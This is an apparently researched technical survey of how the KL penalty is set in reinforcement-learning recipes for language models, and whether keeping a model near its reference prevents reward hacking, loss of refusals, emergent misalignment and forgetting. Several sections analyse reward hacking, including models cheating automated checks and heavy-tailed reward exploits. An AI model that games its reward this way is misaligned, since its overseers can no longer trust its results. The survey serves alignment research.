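For the released models, the developers examined checkpoints every 40 to 100 steps and kept the one with the best development score, so the final KL depends on which checkpoint they kept as well as on β. The β they used for the 70-billion-parameter model, 0.07, was not among the values listed for the sweep.

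### Moving references and a wide clip

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that a policy can move far from its initial reference over thousands of steps, and that updating the reference periodically balances exploration against stability.

With this schedule, β restrains drift within each 400-step period but does not limit the total drift. Suppose a token's log-probability rises by 0.2 nats in every period. After 26 periods it is 5.2 nats higher than at the start, which makes the token about 180 times as likely, yet the token's log-ratio to the current reference never exceeds 0.2. A low KL in the training log would then be weak evidence that the model is still close to the original.

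The schedule matters most in the second reinforcement-learning stage of R1, which lasted 1,700 steps. DeepSeek introduced general instructions and learned rewards, including those for helpfulness and safety, only in the last 400. If the schedule carried over, the final reference was copied at step 1,600, after 300 of those 400 steps, and the penalty would have pulled the model toward that copy for the last 100. DeepSeek kept this phase short because longer training on learned preference rewards could lead to reward hacking, so it evidently did not expect the penalty to prevent that.

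DeepSeek put the penalty in the loss partly because summing it in the reward may discourage long answers. At β = 0.001 and a KL of 0.01 nats per token, a response at R1's limit of 32,768 tokens would lose 0.33, a third of the reward for a correct answer. A response at Tulu's limit of 2,048 tokens would lose about 1 point out of 10. This concern therefore matters more for long reasoning than for the shorter answers in *Tulu 3*.

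The first reinforcement-learning stage of R1 also used an unusually wide clipping range, with ε = 10. The lower limit is 1 − 10 = −9, which no probability ratio can reach, so clipping never affects responses with negative advantages. In responses with positive advantages, a token can become 11 times as likely within one batch before it loses its reward gradient. DeepSeek found that a lower ε could cut off the gradients of many tokens and hurt performance, while a higher one might cause instability. Earlier estimates put the clipped share for ordinary GRPO near 0.1%, but R1 made 16 updates per batch of samples, which gives ratios more time to drift. Because the clipping range is so wide, the KL penalty rarely acts on a token without an opposing reward gradient.

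### Resets at NVIDIA, removal at Skywork

NVIDIA reset its reference model by hand when validation scores fell or stopped improving. *Scaling Up RL* divides the training into eight runs. Near the end of the first, scores became unstable, and continuing with the same settings led to a sharp drop on Codeforces, a set of programming-contest problems. The developers then replaced the reference model with a copy of the current model, cleared the optimizer's running averages and resumed with the same setup, after which scores improved again.

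NVIDIA attributes the stagnation to a KL term that increasingly dominates the loss. The logged loss is weak evidence for this, as explained earlier. With right-or-wrong rewards and 16 responses per group, the smallest nonzero advantage has a magnitude of 0.26. At β = 0.0001, k3 subtracts less than 0.0001 from the advantage of any token that has become more likely than under the reference. The penalty could dominate only through rare tokens that are much more likely under the reference than under the current model. Resetting the reference to the current model removes these large corrections because the two models become identical.

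Clearing the optimizer's averages could also have caused the recovery. No run reset only the reference or only the optimizer, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Later resets are even harder to interpret because, across those runs, NVIDIA also added instruction-following data, penalized responses that failed to end properly, doubled the number of responses per prompt and later raised the length limit from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens.

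NVIDIA also compared plain GRPO at β = 0 and β = 0.0001. Entropy fell sharply early in training without the KL penalty, and the small penalty reduced this fall. Raising the upper clipping limit and adding an adaptive entropy bonus also reduced it. The final recipe combines the penalty with the higher clipping limit and leaves out the entropy bonus because the bonus needs a carefully tuned target.

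Skywork, by contrast, set β to zero in every training stage of its released models. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* bases this decision on an experiment with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Skywork first trained the model with β = 0.001, using the starting model as the reference. It then continued from the resulting checkpoint with a 16,000-token limit, once at β = 0.001 and once at β = 0. In the run with the penalty, KL fell rapidly toward zero and the score on the 2024 AIME barely improved.

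This pull is surprisingly strong for an effective coefficient of at most 0.0005. Response length may explain it. Training a related Skywork model with an 8,000-token limit cut its average response from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400. If the same happened here, raising the limit would have removed much of the reward for brevity, and the penalty could have moved the model back toward the reference's longer answers with little reward opposing it. This is a guess, since the developers did not test it.

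The formula for the test sums the reward loss over mixed groups but the penalty over all prompts, and divides both by the number of tokens in mixed groups. If the code did this, and half the groups were unanimous and similar in length to the mixed ones, the penalty would be twice as strong as β implies. The formula may only contain a notation error, because the developers also write that they removed unanimous groups from training batches to stop them from implicitly raising the relative weight of the KL loss.

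The model could have kept what it learned even with a KL near zero. In principle, 0.92 nats of KL is enough to raise a 40% success rate to 100%. If the plotted value is an average per token, as in the loss, 0.92 nats spread over 8,000 tokens would appear as about 0.0001. The stalled score suggests that the optimizer did not reach such an efficient solution.

NVIDIA argues that the case for removing the penalty often applies to base models, whereas its own run began from a model that could already reason coherently. This doesn't explain Skywork's result, because both developers started from models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. Other differences may better explain it: Skywork used a β ten times larger, kept the original model as its reference, and had a separate entropy bonus that already served one of the purposes of NVIDIA's penalty. Skywork's test is a good argument against keeping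 an old reference at β = 0.001 in a later stage, but it doesn't show whether a smaller β or a reset would have worked.

### Other reasons for dropping the penalty

*Magistral* states that the policy diverges substantially under GRPO with or without the KL penalty, so a reference model isn't worth the compute. The small effective coefficients in the table make divergence despite the penalty plausible for many recipes. But it doesn't happen in every GRPO run, since Skywork's penalty brought the model back almost to the reference.

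Mistral also reports that training on text alone maintained or improved its model's image understanding, instruction following and function calling. The training used no KL penalty, so preserving at least those abilities did not require one. Because β was zero, removing unanimous groups and standardizing advantages over each minibatch could not change the strength of KL regularization through a penalty term.

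*Reasoning Curriculum* omits the KL penalty to encourage exploration. *KairosVL* (2026) tested that idea on a model trained in two rounds, first to recognize patterns in time series and then to reason about them. The developers compared using a KL loss in both rounds, in neither, and only in the first. Using it only in the first round worked best, and they concluded that the penalty stabilizes the learning of basic concepts but restricts the search for new lines of reasoning.

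*DeepSeek-V3.2* similarly advises using a different KL strength for each domain and reports that mathematics can benefit from a weak penalty or none. It gives no coefficients with this advice. DeepSeek trained the model on reasoning, agent tasks and alignment with human preferences in one reinforcement-learning stage, so there may be no single β for the whole model.

### DeepSeek's corrected estimator

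For V3.2, DeepSeek also multiplied k3 by ρ, the correction derived earlier for old samples. DeepSeek blamed unstable training on huge, noisy updates for tokens whose probability had fallen far below the reference model's, and said the change was meant to prevent those updates.

Suppose a token had a probability of 0.1 under both the reference and the old policy, and training has lowered it to 0.001. The gradient of uncorrected k3 with respect to the token's log-probability is −99. If the code differentiates the importance ratio ρ, the corrected version gives 0.01 × log(0.01) = −0.046, which is about 2,000 times weaker. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes the resulting gradient as unbiased, which is true under that condition for each next-token choice but not for whole responses.

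DeepSeek also added a mask that removes a response's reward gradient if the response has a negative advantage and its tokens have become much less likely since sampling. The KL term is outside both the mask and the clip, so the KL penalty supplies the only remaining gradient for a masked response. But ρ is small on most of that response's tokens, so the corrected KL gradient is usually weak.

Another stability measure might distort the KL estimate. DeepSeek samples only from the most likely tokens and applies the same restriction to the current policy during training, but its description does not mention the reference model. If the code rescales the current policy's remaining probabilities to sum to one but leaves the reference unrestricted, the log-ratio of the current policy to the reference increases even when the two models are identical. With 95% of the probability remaining, the increase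 is log(1/0.95) ≈ 0.05 nats per token.

### Several changes at once

None of these changes comes with a separate measurement of its effect on the KL. Between R1 and V3.2, DeepSeek also stopped dividing advantages by σ. In groups of 16, this alone raises the effective coefficient from 0.52β to 1.07β at 50% success, and from 0.35β to 1.07β at 90%. The same nominal β would be two to three times as strong relative to the reward. Some of the benefit from weakening the KL penalty for mathematics could come from offsetting this change, but the published results aren't enough to test that.

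The Allen Institute's recipes changed just as broadly. *Tulu 3* used PPO with a learned baseline and a KL penalty in the reward. *Olmo 3* uses group-relative advantages without dividing by σ. Its developers dropped the division because it inflates the advantages of questions that are too easy or too hard. *Olmo 3* also averages the loss over all tokens in the batch, raises the upper clipping limit and corrects for differences between the generation and training software. With so many changes, comparing the two models' scores would tell us almost nothing about the effect of the KL penalty.

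*Nautile-370M* gives the same reason for dropping σ. Its groups contain only four responses, so subtracting the group mean makes the effective coefficient 4/3 of β relative to the scale of its reward, which comes from a language model's grades and ranges from 0.1 to 1. The report averages the reward loss over tokens and then adds a KL penalty. If the penalty uses a different average, the effective coefficient changes again.

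### Formulas, defaults and running code

A published formula may not match the training run. *DeepTool* gives a GRPO objective with a k3 KL penalty, but its table of settings lists β = 0.0, which removes the penalty.

The formula in *DeepSeek-R1* applies k3 to the probability of a whole response and doesn't divide by length, unlike the token-level version in *DeepSeekMath*. Taken literally, it would give a k3 value of about 22,000 for a response that is 10 nats less likely under the trained model than under the reference. The code probably works token by token, since the report discusses clipping in terms of tokens, but the formula doesn't show how the losses are averaged.

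Loss averages can also depend on hardware settings. *Gazal-R1* (2025), which describes a medical reasoning model, notes that its code averages the loss over the tokens in each local batch. The loss therefore varies slightly with the local batch size, even if the total batch size stays the same. The paper's loss formula has no KL term, so this affects only the reward loss.

Library defaults for the KL coefficient β have varied. Vojnovic and Yun mention a default of 0.04, while *ENIGMA* reports that TRL applies no KL penalty by default. Someone who reruns an old script without setting β may therefore train under a different objective.

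Thinking Machines Lab's *Tutorial 402*, part of the documentation for the company's Tinker training service, shows how much a short page can settle and still leave open. The default coefficient is zero, but the tutorial recommends starting at 0.05. Advantages are rewards minus the group mean, with no division by σ. The code then adds the penalty:

adjusted advantage = advantage + β·(average KL − token's KL).

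The code adds the penalty after centering, so it does not divide β by anything. With the default group size of four and rewards of 0 and 1, the recommended setting has an effective coefficient of 0.05 × 4/3 = 0.067. The 8-billion-parameter model in *Tulu 3* had the same nominal β of 0.05, but its effective coefficient was about 13 times smaller, at 0.005. By default, the code keeps groups in which every response earns the same reward, and in those groups the gradient comes only from the penalty.

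Although this penalty is applied through the advantage, it may act like a penalty in the loss. If the token's KL is its log-ratio, the formula gives the gradient of a k2 loss and leaves out the drift of later tokens. The KL discount factor, a separate setting, might include those tokens. The tutorial's example sets it to 0 and labels this "no discounting", but in reinforcement learning no discounting normally means a factor of 1, while a factor of 0 excludes everything later. Readers would have to check the code to know which meaning applies.

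The tutorial also states that dividing by σ makes wrong answers longer. In Liu and colleagues' derivation, that bias comes from dividing each response's loss by its length. Removing only the division by σ from standard GRPO would change the effective KL coefficient but leave the length bias in place.

Clamps like AlpacaFarm's are the easiest setting to miss, because they usually aren't in the formula or the list of hyperparameters. *Scaling Up RL* names verl as its training framework but gives no version in its description of the setup, so the report doesn't show which clamps, if any, applied to its KL estimate.

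## Experiments on whether closeness to the reference keeps a model safe

The training reports show how far some models moved from their references, but not whether staying closer would have made them safer. Researchers have studied that question separately for reward hacking, the loss of refusals and other safety behavior, and forgetting. Few of these experiments vary β while measuring both the KL and the harm, so much of the evidence about the penalty itself is indirect.

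### How true reward changes with KL

Checking the true reward in RLHF means asking people, which is too expensive to do throughout a run. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its preference labels, then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against the proxies. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

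With d = √KL(π_θ‖π_init), this curve fitted their PPO runs:

gold score = d·(a − b·log d).

The constants a and b depend on the proxy and its training data. The gold score peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), where its derivative is zero, and falls back to its starting value at d = exp(a/b), which is e times as large. Because the KL is d², the whole gain has disappeared at e² ≈ 7.4 times the KL of the peak. The peak depends on a/b, and b changed with the size of the proxy, so no single KL is safe for every reward model.

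A KL that is safe with one optimization method is not necessarily safe with another. Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL is at most log n − (n−1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 nats for n = 60,000. The gold score rose and fell within that small range, whereas with PPO both the rise and the fall took far more KL. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL is a poor measure for comparing methods. Some changes raise the KL without affecting either score, and a well-targeted change can alter behavior substantially while adding little KL.

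Most of Gao and colleagues' PPO runs had no KL penalty. In a separate test, they subtracted KL penalties of different strengths from the reward. The gold score depended only on the KL that the policy reached. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a lower KL on the same curve of gold score against KL, much as stopping the run early would. At a given KL, the penalized runs had higher proxy scores but no measurable gain in gold score. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to hyperparameters.

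The curve also fits methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold score and found that the curve had half the error of a quadratic fit in the KL. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between KL and win rate, but didn't prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse.

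### Distance and direction

More recent experiments mostly support the conclusion that the penalty does little to improve the direction in which a policy moves. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on scores from a 14-billion-parameter judge, with β set to 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Evaluation with a stronger judge showed similar reward hacking at every setting. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) varied β with Dr. GRPO on a summarization task. Larger values kept KL lower but limited exploration. A method that suppresses updates where the reward model is unreliable reached a higher peak gold reward at a moderate KL.

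Even with the same theoretical optimum, the route can matter. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared two ways of loosening the restraint over successive rounds. One replaces the reference with the latest policy after each round. If every round reaches its optimum, round i ends at

π_i ∝ π_ref·exp(i·r/β),

where π_ref is the original reference. Keeping that reference and lowering the coefficient to β/i gives exactly the same optimum. In training, the lowered coefficient beat a fixed β, but the resets did better still. The paper's explanation is that a reset keeps the policy near a region where the reward model has already proved reliable. The best-performing penalty was therefore one that measured distance from a recent policy, not from the original model.

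When a program checks the answers, the KL penalty can preserve cheating that the reference already does. Under the plain objective, responses with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had under the reference. Suppose the reference solves a problem properly 20% of the time and passes the check by cheating 5% of the time. Cheating then makes up a fifth of accepted answers at every β. As β approaches zero, nearly all answers pass, so the cheating rate rises from 5% toward 20%.

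Actual training can end above or below that fifth, because what a model learns on one prompt affects its answers to others. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) found one setting where training left the share of hacks 0.104 below that in the reference's accepted answers. Raising β to 0.3 removed this reduction and cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821. The same pull toward the reference's proportions would help in settings where learning across prompts increases hacking. In sampled GRPO runs, which did not include the penalty test, the effect ranged from a reduction of 0.103 to an increase of 0.663, so whether the pull is desirable depends heavily on the setting.

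A weak penalty may also only delay the damage. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) rewarded a model for its own certainty, which led it to collapse onto nearly deterministic outputs. A penalty with β = 0.005 slowed the collapse, but the variety of outputs was still close to zero by the end.

### Safety before and after training on checkable tasks

A model may lose safety behavior during training even if nobody rewards it for harm. Cho and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models before and after reinforcement learning on math or code, using five sets of harmful prompts. The average share of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points after reinforcement learning, but rose by 24.8 points for two models trained by supervised fine-tuning on reasoning examples.

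The average hides a pattern in the largest test set, 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails:

| Starting model and training | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, math | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, code | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, math | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, math | 26.1% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, math with GRPO | 62.6% | 52.6% |
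| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, math with REINFORCE++ | 62.6% | 38.0% |

The large improvements came from a math model that already answered most harmful requests before the run. All three runs that started from instruction-tuned models, which had safety behavior to lose, got worse on this set. The 32-billion-parameter model worsened by almost four times the standard error, although its results on the four smaller sets barely changed. Reinforcement learning did much less damage than supervised fine-tuning here, but "maintains safety guardrails" is too strong a claim for the 32-billion-parameter model.

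The experiment also provides little evidence about the effect of the KL penalty, because Cho and colleagues did not compare their runs with runs at β = 0. They varied the algorithm, model size and task, and used β = 0.0001 for the 7-billion-parameter models they trained and β = 0.001 for the 32-billion-parameter model.

Checkpoints from *Olmo 3*, whose objective lists no KL penalty, offer a rough comparison. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, measured the share of unsafe final answers on two benchmarks of harmful requests:

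| Reinforcement-learning stage | SORRY-Bench, before and after | AILuminate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct | 5.3% to 3.9% | 8.9% to 9.8% |
| Think | 12.2% to 7.6% | 18.2% to 15.3% |
| From the base model, instruction following | 39.0% to 10.3% | 35.4% to 13.9% |
| From the base model, math | 39.0% to 35.1% | 35.4% to 39.2% |
| From the base model, general tasks | 39.0% to 55.7% | 35.4% to 59.3% |

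Repeating the evaluation of one checkpoint changed its scores by 0.6 to 0.9 points, so the small increase for Instruct on AILuminate could be noise. The changes after training from the base model are much larger and go in both directions. These results show that leaving out a KL penalty does not by itself make a model less safe, but we can't tell from them what a penalty would have done, because the runs had different data and rewards and Latif and colleagues don't report the runs' KL.

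Tests that use only direct harmful requests can also miss a loss of safety. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) found that models trained to use search largely kept refusing such requests but scored lower than their instruction-tuned versions on adversarial safety tests. The drop was larger after GRPO than after PPO.

### When the reference is the unsafe model

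Staying close to the reference helps only if the reference behaves well. Suppose a developer uses GRPO to teach refusals, and all the model's responses to a harmful prompt are unsafe and earn the same reward. Their advantages are then zero, so only the KL loss affects the update, and it pulls the model toward a reference that also answers unsafely. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that differences in safety within a group of responses fade as the responses become more consistent, even while unsafe behavior persists. Its method restores those differences and applies the KL penalty only to benign prompts.

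Latif and colleagues tried to make VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, safer using GRPO with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The unsafe rate went from 15.4% to 15.2%, a change well within the uncertainty, while accuracy on 200 math problems fell from 93% to 88%. Without a run that omits the penalty (β = 0), its effect on these results is unknown.

They had more success with evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and keep a weighted combination of those that score well. Pulling the weights toward their starting values reduced the unsafe rate to 9.9%, from 13.8% without the pull. So staying closer to an unsafe starting model produced a safer one, at least in one run of each kind. This may be because the starting model still had useful safety behavior for training to bring out. The GRPO run used different data and far more prompts, so its failure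 isn't evidence that restraining weights works better than restraining outputs.

In all these runs, the training prompts included a safety instruction that was absent from the final tests. The KL measured during training covers only conversations with that instruction, so it could stay small even if the model's behavior in ordinary chat changed a lot. Latif and colleagues call for a separate evaluation under the conditions in which people will use the model.

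Moving away from the reference can even be useful. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* compared safety-trained models after further fine-tuning on other tasks. Below a chosen limit on the KL, models that had moved further during safety training kept a higher safety reward afterward. The limit excluded runs that damaged helpfulness or greatly reduced variety, so the result supports a larger KL budget only up to that limit.

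### KL as a defense against emergent misalignment

The clearest case of a KL penalty preventing harm comes from supervised fine-tuning. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, sometimes gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine or security. Their training loss was the ordinary supervised loss plus λ times the KL divergence from the original model.

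They then asked the models general questions and questions from the training domain. A language model judged the answers, and an answer counted as misaligned if it was harmful but still coherent. Averaged over the four datasets, the results were:

| λ | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers in the training domain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.8% | 35.7% |
| 0.01 | 14.9% | 36.2% |
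| 0.03 | 10.7% | 34.4% |
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 19.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.04% | 4.5% |
| 1.0 | 0.05% | 2.3% |

Kaczér and colleagues treat the narrow behavior as the task a customer wants the model to learn. At λ = 0.03, the penalty removed over 40% of the broad misalignment but almost none of the narrow behavior. At λ = 0.1, it removed about 91% of the broad misalignment but also nearly half of the narrow behavior. They ran each setting only once. Results at λ = 0.1 were similar with a 32-billion-parameter model.

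The penalty's effect on harmless tasks depended on how much the model's behavior had to change. In one test, the model had to do arithmetic with the meanings of the operators swapped. It solved 30% to 38% of the problems without the penalty, depending on the swap, but at most 1% with λ = 0.1. On questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, the model scored 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it. Unfamiliar material alone evidently doesn't make a task hard to learn under a KL penalty, but having to contradict a strong habit may.

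Kaczér and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO on grade-school math:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 66.3% |
| β = 0 | 90.7% |
| β = 0.1 | 87.7% |
| β = 0.3 | 78.3% |
| β = 1.0 | 61.3% |

At β = 1, training left the model worse than before. These runs measured only learning, so they don't show whether the penalty would prevent emergent misalignment in reinforcement learning.

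Another defense, adding 5% of carefully chosen ordinary instruction data, interfered less with learning. It reduced broad misalignment by 94% on average and left the narrow behavior and the swapped arithmetic intact, though the resulting models' answers were less coherent than those of the KL-trained models. The protection that the KL penalty provides may also not last. Kaczér and colleagues cite work by Soligo and others in which a little further training without the penalty brought the broad misalignment back.

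### Forgetting and the direction of the KL

If a model can forget safety behavior, research on forgetting should be relevant. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on math, science questions or tool use, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. At the same accuracy on the new task, models trained by reinforcement learning had forgotten much less than models trained by supervised fine-tuning. The reinforcement-learning runs used no explicit KL penalty (β = 0), so such a penalty cannot explain the difference.

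Both groups of models followed the same relationship between forgetting and the KL from the starting model, measured on the new task. The R² of 0.96 mentioned earlier comes from a small image classifier, which Shenfeld and colleagues could train to convergence hundreds of times. For language models it was 0.71. In the classifier, they compared several measures of change:

| Measure | R² with forgetting |
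|---|---|
| KL(π_ref‖π_θ) | 0.96 |
| KL(π_θ‖π_ref) | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance | 0.80 |
| Size of the weight change, three measures | 0.34 to 0.58 |

Forward KL predicted forgetting best, but reverse KL predicted it almost as well. A k3 loss reduces forward KL, token by token. However, a 0.03 difference in an image classifier is too little evidence to recommend k3, particularly since the tokens to which the trained model gives little probability are rarely sampled when computing k3.

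Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether the link was more than a correlation. They trained a classifier to tell even digits from odd ones, counting any digit label with the right parity as correct. They worked out which correct labels would move the model least in forward KL, then used those labels for supervised training. The resulting model forgot even less than one trained by reinforcement learning. In this test, forgetting depended on the distribution the model learned rather than on the training algorithm.

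Forgetting is less closely related to KL in larger models. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) compared reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning across several models and datasets, and found a correlation of 0.52 between forward KL and the loss of other skills. A linear fit would therefore explain about 27% of the variation in that loss. Some models with a larger KL had forgotten less than others with a smaller KL. The paper estimated each KL from only 100 examples, which probably weakened the correlation.

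The benchmarks in *RL's Razor* cover knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, coding and instruction following, but not refusals. The experiments therefore don't show whether refusals would follow the same curve or disappear after a much smaller change.

### Whether the coefficients transfer

These studies apply their penalties in different ways. Where a study names GRPO without describing changes to it, we assume in the table that it used the standard form, which puts a KL penalty in the loss, divides advantages by the group's reward standard deviation σ, and averages the loss over each response's tokens.

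| Study | Coefficient | Settings that change its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 0, except in one test | Penalty in the reward, with unstandardized proxy scores |
| *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Varied | Dr. GRPO: no division by σ, fixed divisor for the loss |
| Cho and colleagues, GRPO runs | 0.0001 and 0.001 | Standard GRPO |
| Latif and colleagues, GRPO run | Above 0 | Standard GRPO, groups of 8 |
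| Kaczér and colleagues, supervised | 0.01 to 1 | Penalty in a supervised loss, no advantages |
| Kaczér and colleagues, GRPO runs | 0 to 1 | Standard GRPO, groups of 4 |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | 0 | Dr. GRPO loss, groups of 64 |

Gao and colleagues rescaled their reward scores only after training, and expected this to make little difference because the optimizer cancels the scale of the loss. But the scale of the rewards still matters when there is a KL penalty, so their KL coefficients don't transfer to another reward model.

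The supervised λ doesn't convert to a GRPO β either. Every training token contributes to the supervised loss with the same sign and weight, while GRPO's advantages partly cancel, so the same coefficient would probably restrain a GRPO run more. Kaczér and colleagues also computed their KL from the models' full next-token probabilities, so their penalty could act on tokens with low probability under the trained model, which a sampled k3 estimate would usually miss.

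The GRPO runs are easier to compare with published recipes. With right-or-wrong rewards and groups of four, β = 0.1 gives an effective coefficient of about 0.06. That is more than 100 times the earlier estimate for *DeepSeek-R1*, and about 1,000 times the value for the 7-billion-parameter GRPO runs of Cho and colleagues at 50% success. The conversion is approximate because the math reward in these runs also included formatting terms, but this can hardly explain so large a gap. Developers who use the small coefficients common in reasoning recipes can't assume they will get the protection that Kaczér and colleagues found at λ = 0.1.

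## Whether a KL coefficient can serve as a safety constraint

Raising the small KL coefficients in published reasoning recipes would strengthen the penalty but would not cap the KL divergence. Under the plain objective, E[r] − β·KL, any drift from the reference model is an improvement if it raises the average reward by more than β per nat. A constrained objective would maximize E[r] subject to KL ≤ δ, which rules out drift beyond δ regardless of the reward.

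*Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes a KL penalty as the counterpart of a KL constraint, with the coefficient β as the Lagrange multiplier, the penalty per nat that places the optimum at the limit δ. But the δ for a given β depends on the reward, so a developer who fixes β learns the limit only after training. In the earlier 20% example, multiplying the reward by 10 raised δ from 0.47 to 1.61 nats at β = 0.5.

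### The cap that a penalty implies

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the plain objective does imply a cap on the KL. The reference has zero KL from itself, so its objective value is its average reward, which is at least 0. The optimal policy π* scores at least as well, and its average reward is at most 1:

0 ≤ E_ref[r] ≤ E_π*[r] − β·KL(π*‖π_ref) ≤ 1 − β·KL(π*‖π_ref).

Therefore KL(π*‖π_ref) ≤ 1/β. The same bound holds for any partly trained policy that scores at least as well as the reference on the penalized objective.

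As with correct answers, making a behavior certain requires a KL divergence of at least log(1/q) nats, where q is the behavior's probability under the reference. For a one-in-a-million behavior, the minimum is 13.8 nats.

| β | Cap on the KL (nats) | Rarest behavior that could become certain within the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 0.04 | 25 | 1 in 72 billion |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1 in 10⁴³⁴ |

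At β = 0.001, the cap on KL rules out nothing that matters in practice. The cap also grows with the reward scale. With the 10-point reward in *Tulu 3* and β = 0.05, it is 200 nats.

This cap does not hold for standard GRPO. With an exact reverse-KL loss and division by σ in large groups, the reward term becomes the arcsine expression, which ranges from 0 to π, so the cap rises to π/β. With k3 in the loss and no division by σ, the same argument gives a cap of 1/β on KL(π_ref‖π_θ) but does not bound KL(π_θ‖π_ref).

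### A one-in-a-million behavior at β = 0.1

Suppose a harmful behavior has a reference probability of one in a million and is the only thing that earns a reward of 1. Treat the response as a single choice, as before. Under the plain objective, its odds grow by a factor of e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000, so its optimal probability is

0.022 / (0.022 + 1) ≈ 2.2%.

A 2% rate of serious harm would be alarming, but the penalty has at least kept the behavior rare. The rate depends heavily on β, reaching 50% at β = 0.072 and 99.8% at β = 0.05.

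With k3 in the loss, still without dividing by σ, the harmful behavior rises to 90%, because all the other responses together keep a probability of about β under the formula that Tang and Munos give for the forward-KL optimum. Going from one in a million to 90% adds 12.1 nats of KL(π_θ‖π_ref), a penalty of 1.21 for a gain of 0.9 in reward, but only 2.3 nats of KL(π_ref‖π_θ), a penalty of 0.23. The forward KL depends mainly on how much probability the model has taken away from what the reference usually does, and very little on how rare the new behavior was. A one-in-a-trillion behavior would also end at 90%, with a KL(π_θ‖π_ref) of 24.5 nats, well above the plain objective's cap of 10. The limited pull of k3 on individual favored tokens reflects the same weakness.

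In very large groups, also dividing the advantage by σ raises the probability to 1/(1 + β²) ≈ 99%. Switching to k3 multiplies the odds at the plain optimum by about 400, and dividing by σ multiplies them by another 11.

It would be a mistake to conclude that k3 is always the larger problem, because the contributions depend on the order of the changes. Vojnovic and Yun give exact conditions for groups of two and for very large groups, and the averaged balance derived earlier fills in groups of eight:

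| Penalty in the loss | No division by σ, large groups | Division, groups of 2 | Division, groups of 8 | Division, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact KL(π_θ‖π_ref) | 2% | 2% | Over 99.99% | 100% |
| k3 | 90% | 90% | 96% | 99% |

With the exact KL and large groups, dividing the advantages by the reward standard deviation σ is enough to make the behavior certain, because the effective coefficient βσ is tiny when success is very rare or almost guaranteed. Adding k3 then lowers the behavior's probability slightly. With groups of two, the division has no effect, and k3 causes the whole increase. In this example, β = 0.1 can therefore result in a probability anywhere from 2% to 100%, depending on settings that many reports mention only in passing.

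These percentages are stationary points, where reward and penalty balance, and a finite run may get nowhere near them.

### Reward errors with heavy tails

So far the reward has been bounded, but a learned reward model may have no fixed upper limit, and then even a very low KL may not be enough for safety. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies rewards that equal the true value plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential.

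"Catastrophic Goodhart" proves that if rewards are heavy-tailed under the reference policy, another policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL from the reference. The proof works by moving a little probability to responses with extremely high scores. Suppose scores above t have probability 1/t³ under the reference, and a new policy raises that to 10/t. This adds at least about 10 to the average reward. At t = 1,000,000, only about one response in 100,000 changes, and the KL is about 0.0003 nats. If the reference probability were e⁻ᵗ instead, the same change would give a KL of about 10 nats.

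If the true value is light-tailed, its average also hardly changes when the KL is near zero. The policy then earns an enormous reward but is no better than the reference, which is called catastrophic Goodhart. Capping the KL, or adjusting β to hold it at a target, doesn't remove such policies. Kwa and colleagues expect a capped policy to trade quality for more extreme reward hacks, but they argue this from a toy model and do not prove it.

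The paper's measurements found little evidence of heavy tails in the two reward models tested. Scores looked approximately normal on 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, although results on random tokens were less clear. The paper also reports a direct search for high-scoring token sequences. Producing the best one 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so heavier tails could exist elsewhere.

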